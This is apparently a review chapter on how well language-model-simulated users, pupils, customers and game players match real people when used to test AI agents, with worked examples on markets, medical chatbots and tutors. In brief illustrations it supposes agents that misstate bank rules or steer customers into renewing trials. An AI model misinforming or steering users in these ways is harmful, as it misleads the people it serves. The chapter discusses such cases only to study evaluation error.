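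A simulated pupil can depart from its assigned profile even when the prompt spells out the pupil's misconception. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. They chose these conversations because each contained a breach of the pupil's profile, so the study can't show how common breaches are. Knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had made up 37% of the breaches in an addition exercise, 67% in a subtraction exercise and 55% in a science exercise.

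The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the breaches. GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction pupils, repeated the breach 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 88% when it also saw the original conversation. Some of that increase is expected, because the model had already failed in those same conversations. When the researchers regenerated the conversation from the start, the rate was 70%. Most of the other models also did worse with a conversation than with a single question, so a simulator that does well on single questions may still fail in a conversation.

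More capable models generally did better in this study, but worse in Balog and Bakken's. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' profiles set out what the pupil knew and misunderstood, and more capable models are better at following detailed instructions. A prompt such as "a typical fifth-grader" leaves the model to guess what the pupil doesn't know. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that designers specify a simulated student's state of knowledge, but doesn't test this. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which broke the profile slightly more often at high reasoning effort than with none when it had a conversation to follow.

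### Thinking further ahead than people

Models can also choose more rationally than the people they simulate. Park and colleagues' simulated players made more profitable choices than people did, however detailed their personas were. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that digital twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested agent of economic theory, than like human decision-makers.

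The guessing game measures how far ahead players think. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, and so to average 50, should guess 33. Someone who expects the others to have worked that out should guess 22. After *k* such steps, the guess is

50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which approaches zero, the equilibrium that perfectly rational players would reach if they all knew one another to be perfectly rational.

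In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, people guessed about 37 on average, less than one full step from 50. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a later comparison in which frontier models guessed about 18, or two and a half steps. That is too many steps to win against people, because a player who expected them to average 37 would guess two-thirds of that, about 25, and beat the models.

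In an earlier paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo explains the gap by how each side reaches an answer. People have limited time and attention, so they stop after a step or two. A model has met the worked solution in textbooks and can retrieve it without doing the steps. Teo writes this as

human choice = strategic solution + *δ*

where *δ* is the systematic departure that limited computation produces, and proposes that *δ* is close to zero for models playing familiar games.

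Teo's own review of fifteen studies only partly supports the idea that models are hyper-rational. Models came closer to equilibrium than people in guessing games, and in one study of the ultimatum game they moved towards the theoretical solution as their reasoning improved. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was much further than people from the strategic solution. The review's evidence is also limited, because two of the fifteen studies had no human group and Teo took most of the findings from abstracts.

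In the later paper, Teo studied how reasoning depth varies among simulated players by running six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each size concentrated on one or two guesses, whereas people spread over several depths. Guesses tended to fall as the models grew, with two exceptions. One mid-sized model's guess dropped from about 45 to about 1 when Teo stored its parameters less precisely. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which is higher than the average person's guess. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the top of the scale instead of the middle. Frontier models therefore show greater foresight in this game, but not all models do. Raising the temperature only scattered guesses around the same depth, so a testbed would need a mix of different players to reproduce the human range.

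The effect of an agent that sells or negotiates depends on how far ahead its customers look. If a shopping agent recommends a free trial that renews at a high price, simulated customers who anticipate the renewal will decline or cancel in time, and the test won't show the cost to people who don't anticipate it.

### How knowledgeable users hide an agent's errors

The general knowledge of the model playing the user matters more in some tasks than in others. In a shop benchmark, that knowledge can't reveal the status of an invented order. But in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the model playing the retired librarian who finds "VPN" baffling has knowledge of VPNs, so it may follow an explanation that would confuse a real user like the librarian. Lee and colleagues warn that leaked knowledge could inflate agents' scores in this way, but they did not measure the effect.

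When simulated users know more than real ones, a test can understate how many people an agent's false statements would mislead. If an agent states a falsehood in a share *e* of conversations, and a share *s* of users would notice and object, then a share *e*(1 − *s*) of all users leave misinformed. Suppose a bank's agent misstates a rule about overdraft fees in 50 of every 1,000 conversations. If 20% of real customers would notice and object, 40 in 1,000 leave misinformed. If 90% of simulated customers do, only 5 in 1,000 leave misinformed, one-eighth as many.

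The test can also pick the wrong agent. Suppose a second agent makes only 25 errors per 1,000 conversations, all about the bank's internal records, which no customer can check. It misinforms 25 customers in 1,000, whether they are simulated or real. The first agent misinforms 5 simulated customers in 1,000 but 40 real ones, so it scores better in the simulated test even though it does more harm to real customers.

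Excessive cooperation can partly offset excessive knowledge, because a simulated customer may notice a mistake and still go along with it, as GPT-4o did with the wrong airline booking. If half the simulated bank customers who notice the false rule let it pass, only 45% object, and the first agent misinforms 27.5 in 1,000. That is much closer to the true figure of 40, but only because the two errors partly cancel out. Making these customers more assertive without making them less knowledgeable would push the estimate back towards 5.

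## Cooperation and compounding errors in simulated populations

The bank customers in the last example each talked to the agent alone, so one customer's mistake never affected another. In a simulated market or society, people also respond to one another, so one person's error affects what the next person does. If one simulated shopper buys too readily and leaves a glowing review, the next shopper reads it and buys too.

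Suppose that each resident of a street pays into a shared fund with a probability of 10%, plus 0.6 times the share of residents who paid the week before. Payments settle at 25%, because 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 25%. If simulated residents start from 15% instead of 10%, they settle at 37.5%, so an individual error of 5 points becomes a group error of 12.5. In general, an individual error *ε* grows to

group error = *ε* / (1 − *b*)

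where *b*, which must be below 1, measures how strongly people follow one another. If they avoid what others do, as diners avoid a crowded restaurant, *b* is negative and interaction shrinks the error.

### A market without customers and a population without contact

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which AI agents trade with one another. Up to 100 assistant agents shop on behalf of customers among up to 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, each represented by its own agent. The assistants search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

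The customers never say anything after their first request. Each one is a record, such as that of Alice Babel, who wants a Crispy Flautas Plate at a place with outdoor seating and live music. A formula determines how well the assistant served her:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. This market cannot include a customer who would give up the live music for a cheaper meal, or one who rejects the assistant's choice and tells it to look again.

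Bansal and colleagues compared the results with calculated benchmarks, such as the best possible purchase for every customer, but not with human shoppers. The missing human comparison matters little for their clearest finding, because it concerns the agents themselves. Assistants chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third, so the business that responded fastest had a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

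The consequences for a real market are much less certain, because the simulated businesses and customers in these experiments don't learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, businesses might race to answer first, and customers who got poor meals might stop using the assistant. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that a simulation's results can depend mainly on its rules for who sees what and who acts when. The rule that sets the order of offers would matter even if every simulated customer were perfectly realistic.

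*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates far more customers, but they don't interact with each other. It uses a list of 1,290 attributes to create 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive. Some records come from sources such as biographies, product reviews and surveys. For the others, a program draws the attributes one at a time so that, for example, a persona's education fits its age. A language model then plays a persona who answers a survey, chats, or uses a website or app.

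The researchers ran 18,189 trials, none of which affected any other, and call simulating interacting agents "a deliberate non-goal". Keeping the trials separate prevents one persona's error from spreading to others, but it also prevents recommendations and rumours from spreading.

Human raters checked the persona records but not how the personas behaved. Six people rated the quality of 100 personas extracted from real sources at an average of 4.1 out of 5. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 played the personas and also judged whether they showed an assigned trait, or its opposite, as instructed. It judged that they did in 366 of 400 trials, but all five personas told to be impolite in an app failed to be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do.

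The results also depended heavily on which model played the personas. On one product page, the share of personas choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% across three models. The personas were the same each time, so simulating more of them would not remove the difference.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a network

To find out what happens when simulated people interact, researchers need a human group that played by the same rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) uses one from an earlier experiment in which more than 600 people at a time played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating in this game means giving up a personal gain for a better joint result, which is different from being a customer who is easy for an agent to serve.

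Each player chose green (cooperate) or brown (defect) once per round, and the choice applied to all of the player's neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 units each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. A player with four cooperating neighbours therefore earned 28 by cooperating and 40 by defecting.

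One network was a lattice, a grid in which each of 625 players had four neighbours. The other was heterogeneous, with 604 players who each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In a control version of each, the links changed every round, so players could not build lasting relationships. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which analyses the same human data, cooperation on the fixed networks fell from about 60% to about 35% and then stayed roughly level. People cooperated about equally on both, although theory had suggested that a heterogeneous network would promote cooperation.

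Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced each player with a language model. Every round, the model received its own and its neighbours' last choices and earnings. The prompt used the colours and left out the game's name so that the model would be less likely to recognize the game. The prompt also described the neighbours as human, which substantially affected how the model played.

The researchers first tried nine open models on the lattice, including Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM models, and cooperation varied widely. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Two Llama models with weakened post-training also behaved differently from the originals. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the main tests because its average was closest to the human average, so some of its later agreement with people on the lattice is a result of that selection.

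The table gives the mean and standard deviation, across players, of the share of rounds in which each player cooperated.

| Network | Mean, people | Mean, Llama 4 | Spread, people | Spread, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed links | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed links | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing links | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
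| Heterogeneous, changing links | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The simulated groups reproduced the early fall in cooperation, the later levelling off and the similarity between the two fixed networks. The simulated and human curves correlated at about 0.6 on both fixed networks. Their round-to-round changes correlated more weakly, at 0.28 on the lattice and 0.15 on the heterogeneous network.

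The individual simulated players were much less realistic. On the fixed lattice, the spread in their cooperation rates was 0.41 times the human spread, and chance could account for most of it. In a game of 50 rounds, identical players who each cooperated at random 29% of the time would have a spread of about 0.064, close to the observed 0.069.

The players' consistency supports the same conclusion. People on the lattice repeated their previous choice 64.0% of the time, compared with the 53.5% expected if players chose independently at the human average. The Llama 4 players repeated theirs 57.9% of the time, close to the 58.7% expected from independent choices. On this measure, these 625 players behave as if they all chose at random with the same odds.

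The nearly human spread in behaviour on the fixed heterogeneous network may come from players' positions in the network rather than from the model simulating different kinds of people. A player with 16 neighbours faces a different situation from one with two, so identical players can behave differently. On the lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, most of the variety disappears.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the human players with a hypothetical group in which everyone cooperated at random at the human average rate. This group came closer to the human distribution than Llama 4 did on the fixed heterogeneous network and on the lattice with changing links. The group had the advantage of being given the correct average, but a realistic simulation should still be able to match the human distribution better than identical random players do.

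Changing the temperature, or telling the model that it was a high-school student, a man or a woman, made little difference. Qwen3 32B also produced too narrow a spread. All nine models were open, so the study does not show how the strongest commercial models would play.

### How wrong individual rules can produce the right curve

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) describes the human players as a mixture of cooperators, defectors and "moody conditional cooperators". In the networked experiment, a person's chance of cooperating varied roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated, and this relationship differed depending on whether the person had just cooperated or defected.

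Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours, but often too strongly. On the fixed lattice, after defecting, it responded in the opposite direction to people. After cooperating, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points.

The group average can hide such errors because it combines two groups of players, those who cooperated in the last round and those who defected. Suppose that 40% of players cooperate. If 70% of the cooperators do so again and 20% of the defectors switch to cooperating, the next round's average is

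0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40

Now suppose that only 25% of cooperators repeat their choice, but 50% of defectors switch:

0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.40

Cooperation stays at 40% indefinitely in both groups, so their curves are identical. But if an AI agent persuades everyone to cooperate for one round, 70% of the first group will cooperate in the next round and only 25% of the second. A tester who had matched only the curve could conclude that the agent's advice backfires, even though its benefit would partly last. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues argue that matching a group's average may be enough to forecast that average under similar conditions, but not to predict how people respond to an intervention.

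### What random players changed

Some participants in the human experiment may have had no stable strategy. To imitate them, the researchers replaced 20% of the Llama 4 players with players who chose at random, cooperating half the time.

On the fixed lattice, the correlation between simulated and human round-to-round changes then rose from 0.28 to 0.47, but the average gap between the two curves grew slightly, from 8.3 to 9.3 percentage points. The error in the chance of cooperating again after cooperating fell from about 40 points to about 25. Part of that improvement may arise simply because random players ignore their neighbours, which dilutes a response that is too strong.

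The random players also changed how the others behaved. The share of repeated choices rose from 57.9% to 63.3%, almost the human level, even though a random player repeats the last choice only half the time. The remaining Llama 4 players must therefore have repeated their choices about 67% of the time. Because the players interact, a tester can't predict how a mixed group will behave by averaging the two kinds of player.

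The researchers also tried other proportions, and the simulated curve came closest to the human one when 60% of the players were random, with an average gap of 3.7 percentage points. Llama 4 cooperated too little and the random players too much, so their errors partly cancelled out. A tester looking only at the curve would have picked a population in which most people choose at random.

### Too cooperative or too selfish

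Llama 4 cooperated less than people in three of the four conditions and more in the fourth. Other studies find much larger errors, with models cooperating too much. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared open models with people over 100 rounds. In the version with shuffled partners, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models exceeded 80%. This fits the older result that GPT-3.5 cooperated far more than people in a single round.

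Some of this cooperation seems to barely depend on the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial and open models play a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a stated probability. When that probability is below one half, the group does best on average by paying nothing.

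Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and the money could not help them. Several correctly identified which strategy would earn more but kept paying the same amount. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most paid less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

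The study had no human players, but Huynh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high. If simulated people pay regardless of the risk, a test can't show whether an agent's warning would change anyone's behaviour.

Six players who each pay exactly 20 also reach the target with nothing to spare. In groups that mixed two models, one player who contributed too little in the last round could make the group miss the target. A test with six copies of the same dependable model would not reveal this weakness, even though each copy's contribution differs from a less dependable player's by only a few units.

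Extra reasoning can push models the other way. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games, where everyone benefits from a common fund whether or not they pay in. This resembles the excess foresight models show in guessing games, because not paying usually maximizes a player's own earnings. People typically contribute generously at first and then less, so a population of free riders would be too selfish from the first round.

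Reasoning is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference, because the studies also used different games, payoffs and instructions. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested three small models with a reasoning mode. Two of them cooperated most when they played repeatedly and belonged to competing teams. But in that condition, the researchers also prompted the models to aim for the highest group score, so they may simply have been following instructions.

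Models can also err by coordinating poorly, rather than by being too cooperative or too selfish. Teo's review includes a study in which GPT-4 and other models did worse than people in a game where two players with different preferences have to coordinate.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a general correction, such as lowering every result on the assumption that simulated populations cooperate too much. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, warns that a motive inferred from a model's choices holds only for the contexts and prompts tested. A tester would need human data from a similar situation to learn even the direction of the error.

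### When a narrower spread stops a crowd

Simulated people can match real people on average and still produce the opposite group outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose 100 customers are considering a boycott of a company over its AI agent, and each will join once a certain number of others have. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the customer with threshold 0 starts, and each customer's joining triggers the next until all 100 have joined. If the customer with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the boycott would stop after one person, although the average threshold would hardly change.

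Now suppose that simulated customers have the same average threshold, 49.5, but only 0.70 times the human spread, as in survey answers simulated from demographics. Each threshold moves closer to the average:

simulated threshold = 49.5 + 0.70 × (human threshold − 49.5)

The lowest threshold is now 14.85 and the highest 84.15. Every simulated customer waits for at least 15 others, so nobody starts. The test predicts no boycott, even though every real customer would join one. If the company had interviewed the same simulated customers separately, it would have found the correct average and missed only the most and least hesitant.

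Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity in such chain reactions, since someone who acts without waiting can fill a gap. In the simulated crowd, however, at least 15 people would have to do so at once. Simulated people may also behave too randomly or not randomly enough. Park and colleagues' simulations repeated their survey answers more often than people did, while the Llama 4 players repeated their choices less often.

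A narrower spread can also make a simulated chain reaction too large. Suppose that half of 100 customers will adopt a product once 5 others have, and the other half once 75 have, and that a sales agent begins by signing up 20 people outside the group. The first half of the real customers join, bringing the total to 70, and the other half keep waiting. If the simulated customers' thresholds have the same average of 40 but only 0.70 times the spread, the two thresholds become 15.5 and 64.5. The 20 outsiders are still enough to bring in the first half, but the resulting total of 70 now brings in the second half too. All 100 simulated customers adopt the product, twice as many as in the real group.

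## Predicting what agents do to real people

When a customer asks an agent for a refund, a program can check the shop's database to see whether the agent issued it. But a chatbot that advises a patient about a headache needs to help the patient make a better decision, and a tutor needs to help a pupil learn. To test agents like the chatbot and the tutor, a simulated user has to learn and make decisions as a real person would, as well as talk like one.

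An agent can complete a task without helping the person. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, then did worse on exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. A testbed that counted only solved practice problems would have recorded the unrestricted version as a success.

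An agent's effect on someone is a difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens:

effect = outcome with the agent − outcome without it

A randomized trial estimates an agent's average effect by comparing people who were given the agent with people who weren't. A simulation can estimate that effect correctly only if it predicts both groups' outcomes accurately or makes the same error in both. Park and colleagues' simulated experiments inflated treatment effects, which shows that such errors don't reliably cancel out.

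### A medical trial with real and simulated patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults in late 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

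Three randomly chosen groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Finally, they replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o and ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot.

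| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right level of care (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| Simulated patients using a chatbot | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that at most about 48% of them named one. A developer who compared the simulated patients with this control group would have concluded that the chatbots improved both answers, when in the trial they improved neither and apparently made people worse at naming conditions.

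The simulation had no control group of its own, so it did not measure how well the simulated patients would have done without a chatbot. GPT-4o chose the right level of care more often when it answered directly (64.7%) than when it played a patient and consulted a chatbot (57.3%).

The simulated patients also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where they scored 10 points higher at choosing the level of care, people scored only about two or three points higher, and that estimate is uncertain. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores showed no relationship. Medical exam questions couldn't replace human testing either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while its human users scored below 20% on the scenario.

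### Where the medical conversations failed

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases. In conversation with people, they mentioned one in about 69, and people included one in their final answer in fewer than 35. The loss was greater between the model's suggestions and the person's answer than between the person's symptoms and the model's suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations to see what went wrong. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those people supplied more later. One person with symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a bleed on the brain in similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised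 one of the two to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People also had trouble using what the chatbots told them. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. One person trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

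Bean and colleagues did not analyse the simulated conversations, so we can only infer why the simulated patients did better. The prompt contained the whole scenario and instructions to use simple words, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. Nothing in it would make a patient overlook a symptom or misunderstand advice. It did include the sentence "You do not have any medical knowledge", but such an instruction doesn't remove what a model knows, as the simulated novices in education show. GPT-4o could still recognize that a sudden headache is worth mentioning and that one of the chatbot's suggestions fits better than the others.

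The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did, so running the same patient ten times revealed little more than running it once. In the human trial, about 60 different people tried each combination, and each decided what to mention.

The participants were healthy people working from a written description. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or be too frightened to describe them well. The chatbots were models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their human users would benefit. The study tested only one short prompt for simulating patients, so it can't show that a better simulator would also fail.

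### Predicting answers and purchases

A simulated user is worth adding to a test only if it predicts people's results better than testing the model alone. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) checked this with 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. People answered some questions on their own and others with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also gave the questions directly to both models, then had GPT-4o play the user.

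The table shows how well each method predicted the share of people who answered a question correctly with a chatbot's help. It covers only questions held back from training and gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o as chatbot | Average error | Correlation, Llama as chatbot | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user, prompted | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
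| Simulated user, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Overall, the prompted simulated user predicted people's results no better than leaving the user out, and clearly worse when Llama was the chatbot. Using another team's prompt made little difference. The simulated users rarely made the mistakes people make, so there were far too many questions they always got right. Fine-tuning on people's conversations about other questions helped, though those questions came from the same exam and the conversations involved the same two chatbots.

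Real users caused errors mainly by changing the question. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that people got wrong with its help. In 64% of those conversations, GPT-4o gave the person a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person asked a slightly different question or left out a number. But people also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, especially Llama's. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by only five to nine when people used them.

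Some participants answered each question alone before consulting the chatbot. After consulting it, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. The overall effect therefore depends on how many people start out wrong. If 60% do, the share of right answers rises by about 28 points (0.54 × 60 − 0.10 × 40). If only 10% of simulated users start out wrong and they change their answers at the same rates, the share falls by about 4 points (0.54 × 10 − 0.10 × 90). Simulated users who know too much at the start would thus make a chatbot that helps people appear to harm them.

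Shopping has no right answer, so a simulator has to predict what a particular customer would choose. In Sun, Lu and colleagues' *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks as each person's digital twin, using a description that included the person's habits, personality and even shopping preferences inferred from those same sessions.

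The people and their twins sent about the same number of messages (1.9 and 2.1 per session) but chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. The twins clicked on more of the recommended products and asked more of the follow-up questions that Rufus suggested. They also chose less varied products, with duplicates making up 45% of their selections, compared with 23% of people's.

Sun and colleagues report close agreement on whether to buy, with a score of 0.9 out of 1. However, the instructions encouraged participants to choose a product and all of them did, so a program that always bought something would have scored 1. The low agreement on which product to buy is also hard to interpret, because nobody measured how often the same person would choose the same monitor twice.

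People were more satisfied with their purchases than the twins were (4.5 versus 3.97 out of 5), but people also reported problems that the twins rarely mentioned, such as being shown clothes for the wrong gender. A company could use the twins to check whether customers can find their way through the assistant. To check whether the assistant steers customers towards more expensive products, the company would need to know what they would have bought without it, which the study did not measure.

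### Feelings, beliefs and reliance

Testers don't always have to simulate how a person changes. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to test chatbots for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have had a childhood. They then used real people to find out how such behaviour affects users.

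Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played a user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. Other models then checked the chatbots' replies for the 14 behaviours. Nine of the behaviours first appeared after the opening turn in at least half of the conversations where they occurred, so single-question tests would have missed much of this behaviour. The behaviours were most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

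In the human part of the study, 1,101 people each talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini. The first was prompted to behave in human-like ways often, and the second to do so rarely. On a five-point questionnaire about how human-like the chatbot seemed, the first version averaged 4 and the second 3.25. People who used the first version were also more likely to describe it in words that fit a person.

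This supports using the automated test to predict how human-like a chatbot will seem, at least when the difference is large. The two versions were deliberate extremes, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the small differences among the four commercial chatbots. A chatbot can also seem human without making people dependent on it, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people came to rely on the chatbot or felt better or worse afterwards.

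None of these four comparisons of simulated and real users measured lasting persuasion or emotional reliance. In Chen's study of the matchmaking service, simulated customers responded much more eagerly to a sales pitch than real ones did. But the study compared only the customer's next message, so it didn't test whether simulated customers' beliefs changed as much as real customers' did, or whether any change lasted.

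A simulated user can't easily show whether persuasion lasts. Someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory drops from 80 to 60 on a rating scale may still be at 60 two months later, or back at 80. When a model playing that person reports a 60, it has only produced the number that seems to fit the conversation so far. The tester would have to decide what the simulated person remembers two months later, and that choice could determine the result. Evidence about how long persuasion lasts has to come from people, as in the conspiracy belief experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite.

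Emotional reliance develops over time, as a person returns to a chatbot and perhaps sees less of other people. A simulated user that starts afresh in every conversation has no history with the chatbot and no friends to see less of. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests how chatbots might affect people in conversations of up to six turns. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5 to simulate the users after five experts rated how realistic six models seemed in that role. Such ratings can show that a simulated user seems realistic in a short conversation, but not that its well-being would change as a real person's would.

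### What a simulated pupil remembers

When a model plays a pupil, the lesson is added to the text it reads. Its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same, so it doesn't learn during the lesson the way a person does. If that text is still available during a test, the model can consult the lesson as it answers, like a person taking an open-book exam.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that explain to patients how to care for themselves after leaving hospital. After each conversation, the simulated patient answers questions about its diagnosis, medicines and follow-up appointments. The researchers first remove the medical details from its persona so that it can't just repeat them. But it can still consult the full conversation, whereas a real patient at home has only a memory of it and perhaps a leaflet.

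The best chatbot scored 0.72 out of 1 on this test. Every chatbot scored lower with anxious or distrustful patients, which could help developers find weaknesses. Jang and colleagues describe the score as a stand-in for what the simulated patient retains, not a measure of real learning. They describe the benchmark as a screening step before tests with people.

Trials can measure learning directly by testing students afterwards. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on material for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school. AI tutors can therefore teach students who use them, but many students in ordinary schools don't use them.

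### Students who do not open the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo is the AI tutor on the educational website Khan Academy, and it asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which often included other software.

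The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from practising on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The tutor, Khanmigo, may have added little because pupils seldom wrote to it. Of the 563 pupils whose records the researchers could match in the second year, 96% tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. After making a mistake, the typical pupil wrote to it only 17% of the time.

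The messages pupils did send seldom resembled a conversation with a tutor. Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions made up 39.4% of them, and clicks on ready-made prompts another 24.2%. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were off-task or showed little effort. One pupil asked for an essay about the history of pizza, and another told the tutor to just give the answer because the question was already marked wrong.

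In a typical testbed, the simulated pupil can't ignore the tutor. The program passes it the tutor's message and asks for a reply, and the model writes one. To simulate non-use, a testbed needs an extra step before the conversation, in which the pupil makes a mistake and decides whether to ask for help at all. The tutor's average benefit per mistake is then

average benefit = *u* × *e*

where *u* is the share of mistakes after which pupils use the tutor, and *e* is the average benefit when they do. Across all the pupils, *u* was about one in six. A testbed in which pupils always use the tutor would therefore overstate its benefit about sixfold, even if every simulated conversation were perfectly realistic.

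The simulation could also favour the wrong tutor. Suppose one tutor clears up 60% of the misunderstandings that pupils bring to it, but pupils use it after 10% of their mistakes. Another clears up 40%, but pupils use it after 25% of their mistakes. The first tutor looks better in the simulation, but in a classroom it clears up 6 misunderstandings for every 100 mistakes, while the second clears up 10.

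Multiplying a simulated benefit by a realistic rate of use can still give a wrong estimate, because the pupils who ask for help may differ from those who don't. According to Oreopoulos and Low, when schools just make educational software available, the pupils who need it least tend to use it most. If those pupils also gain least from each conversation, the estimate will be too high.

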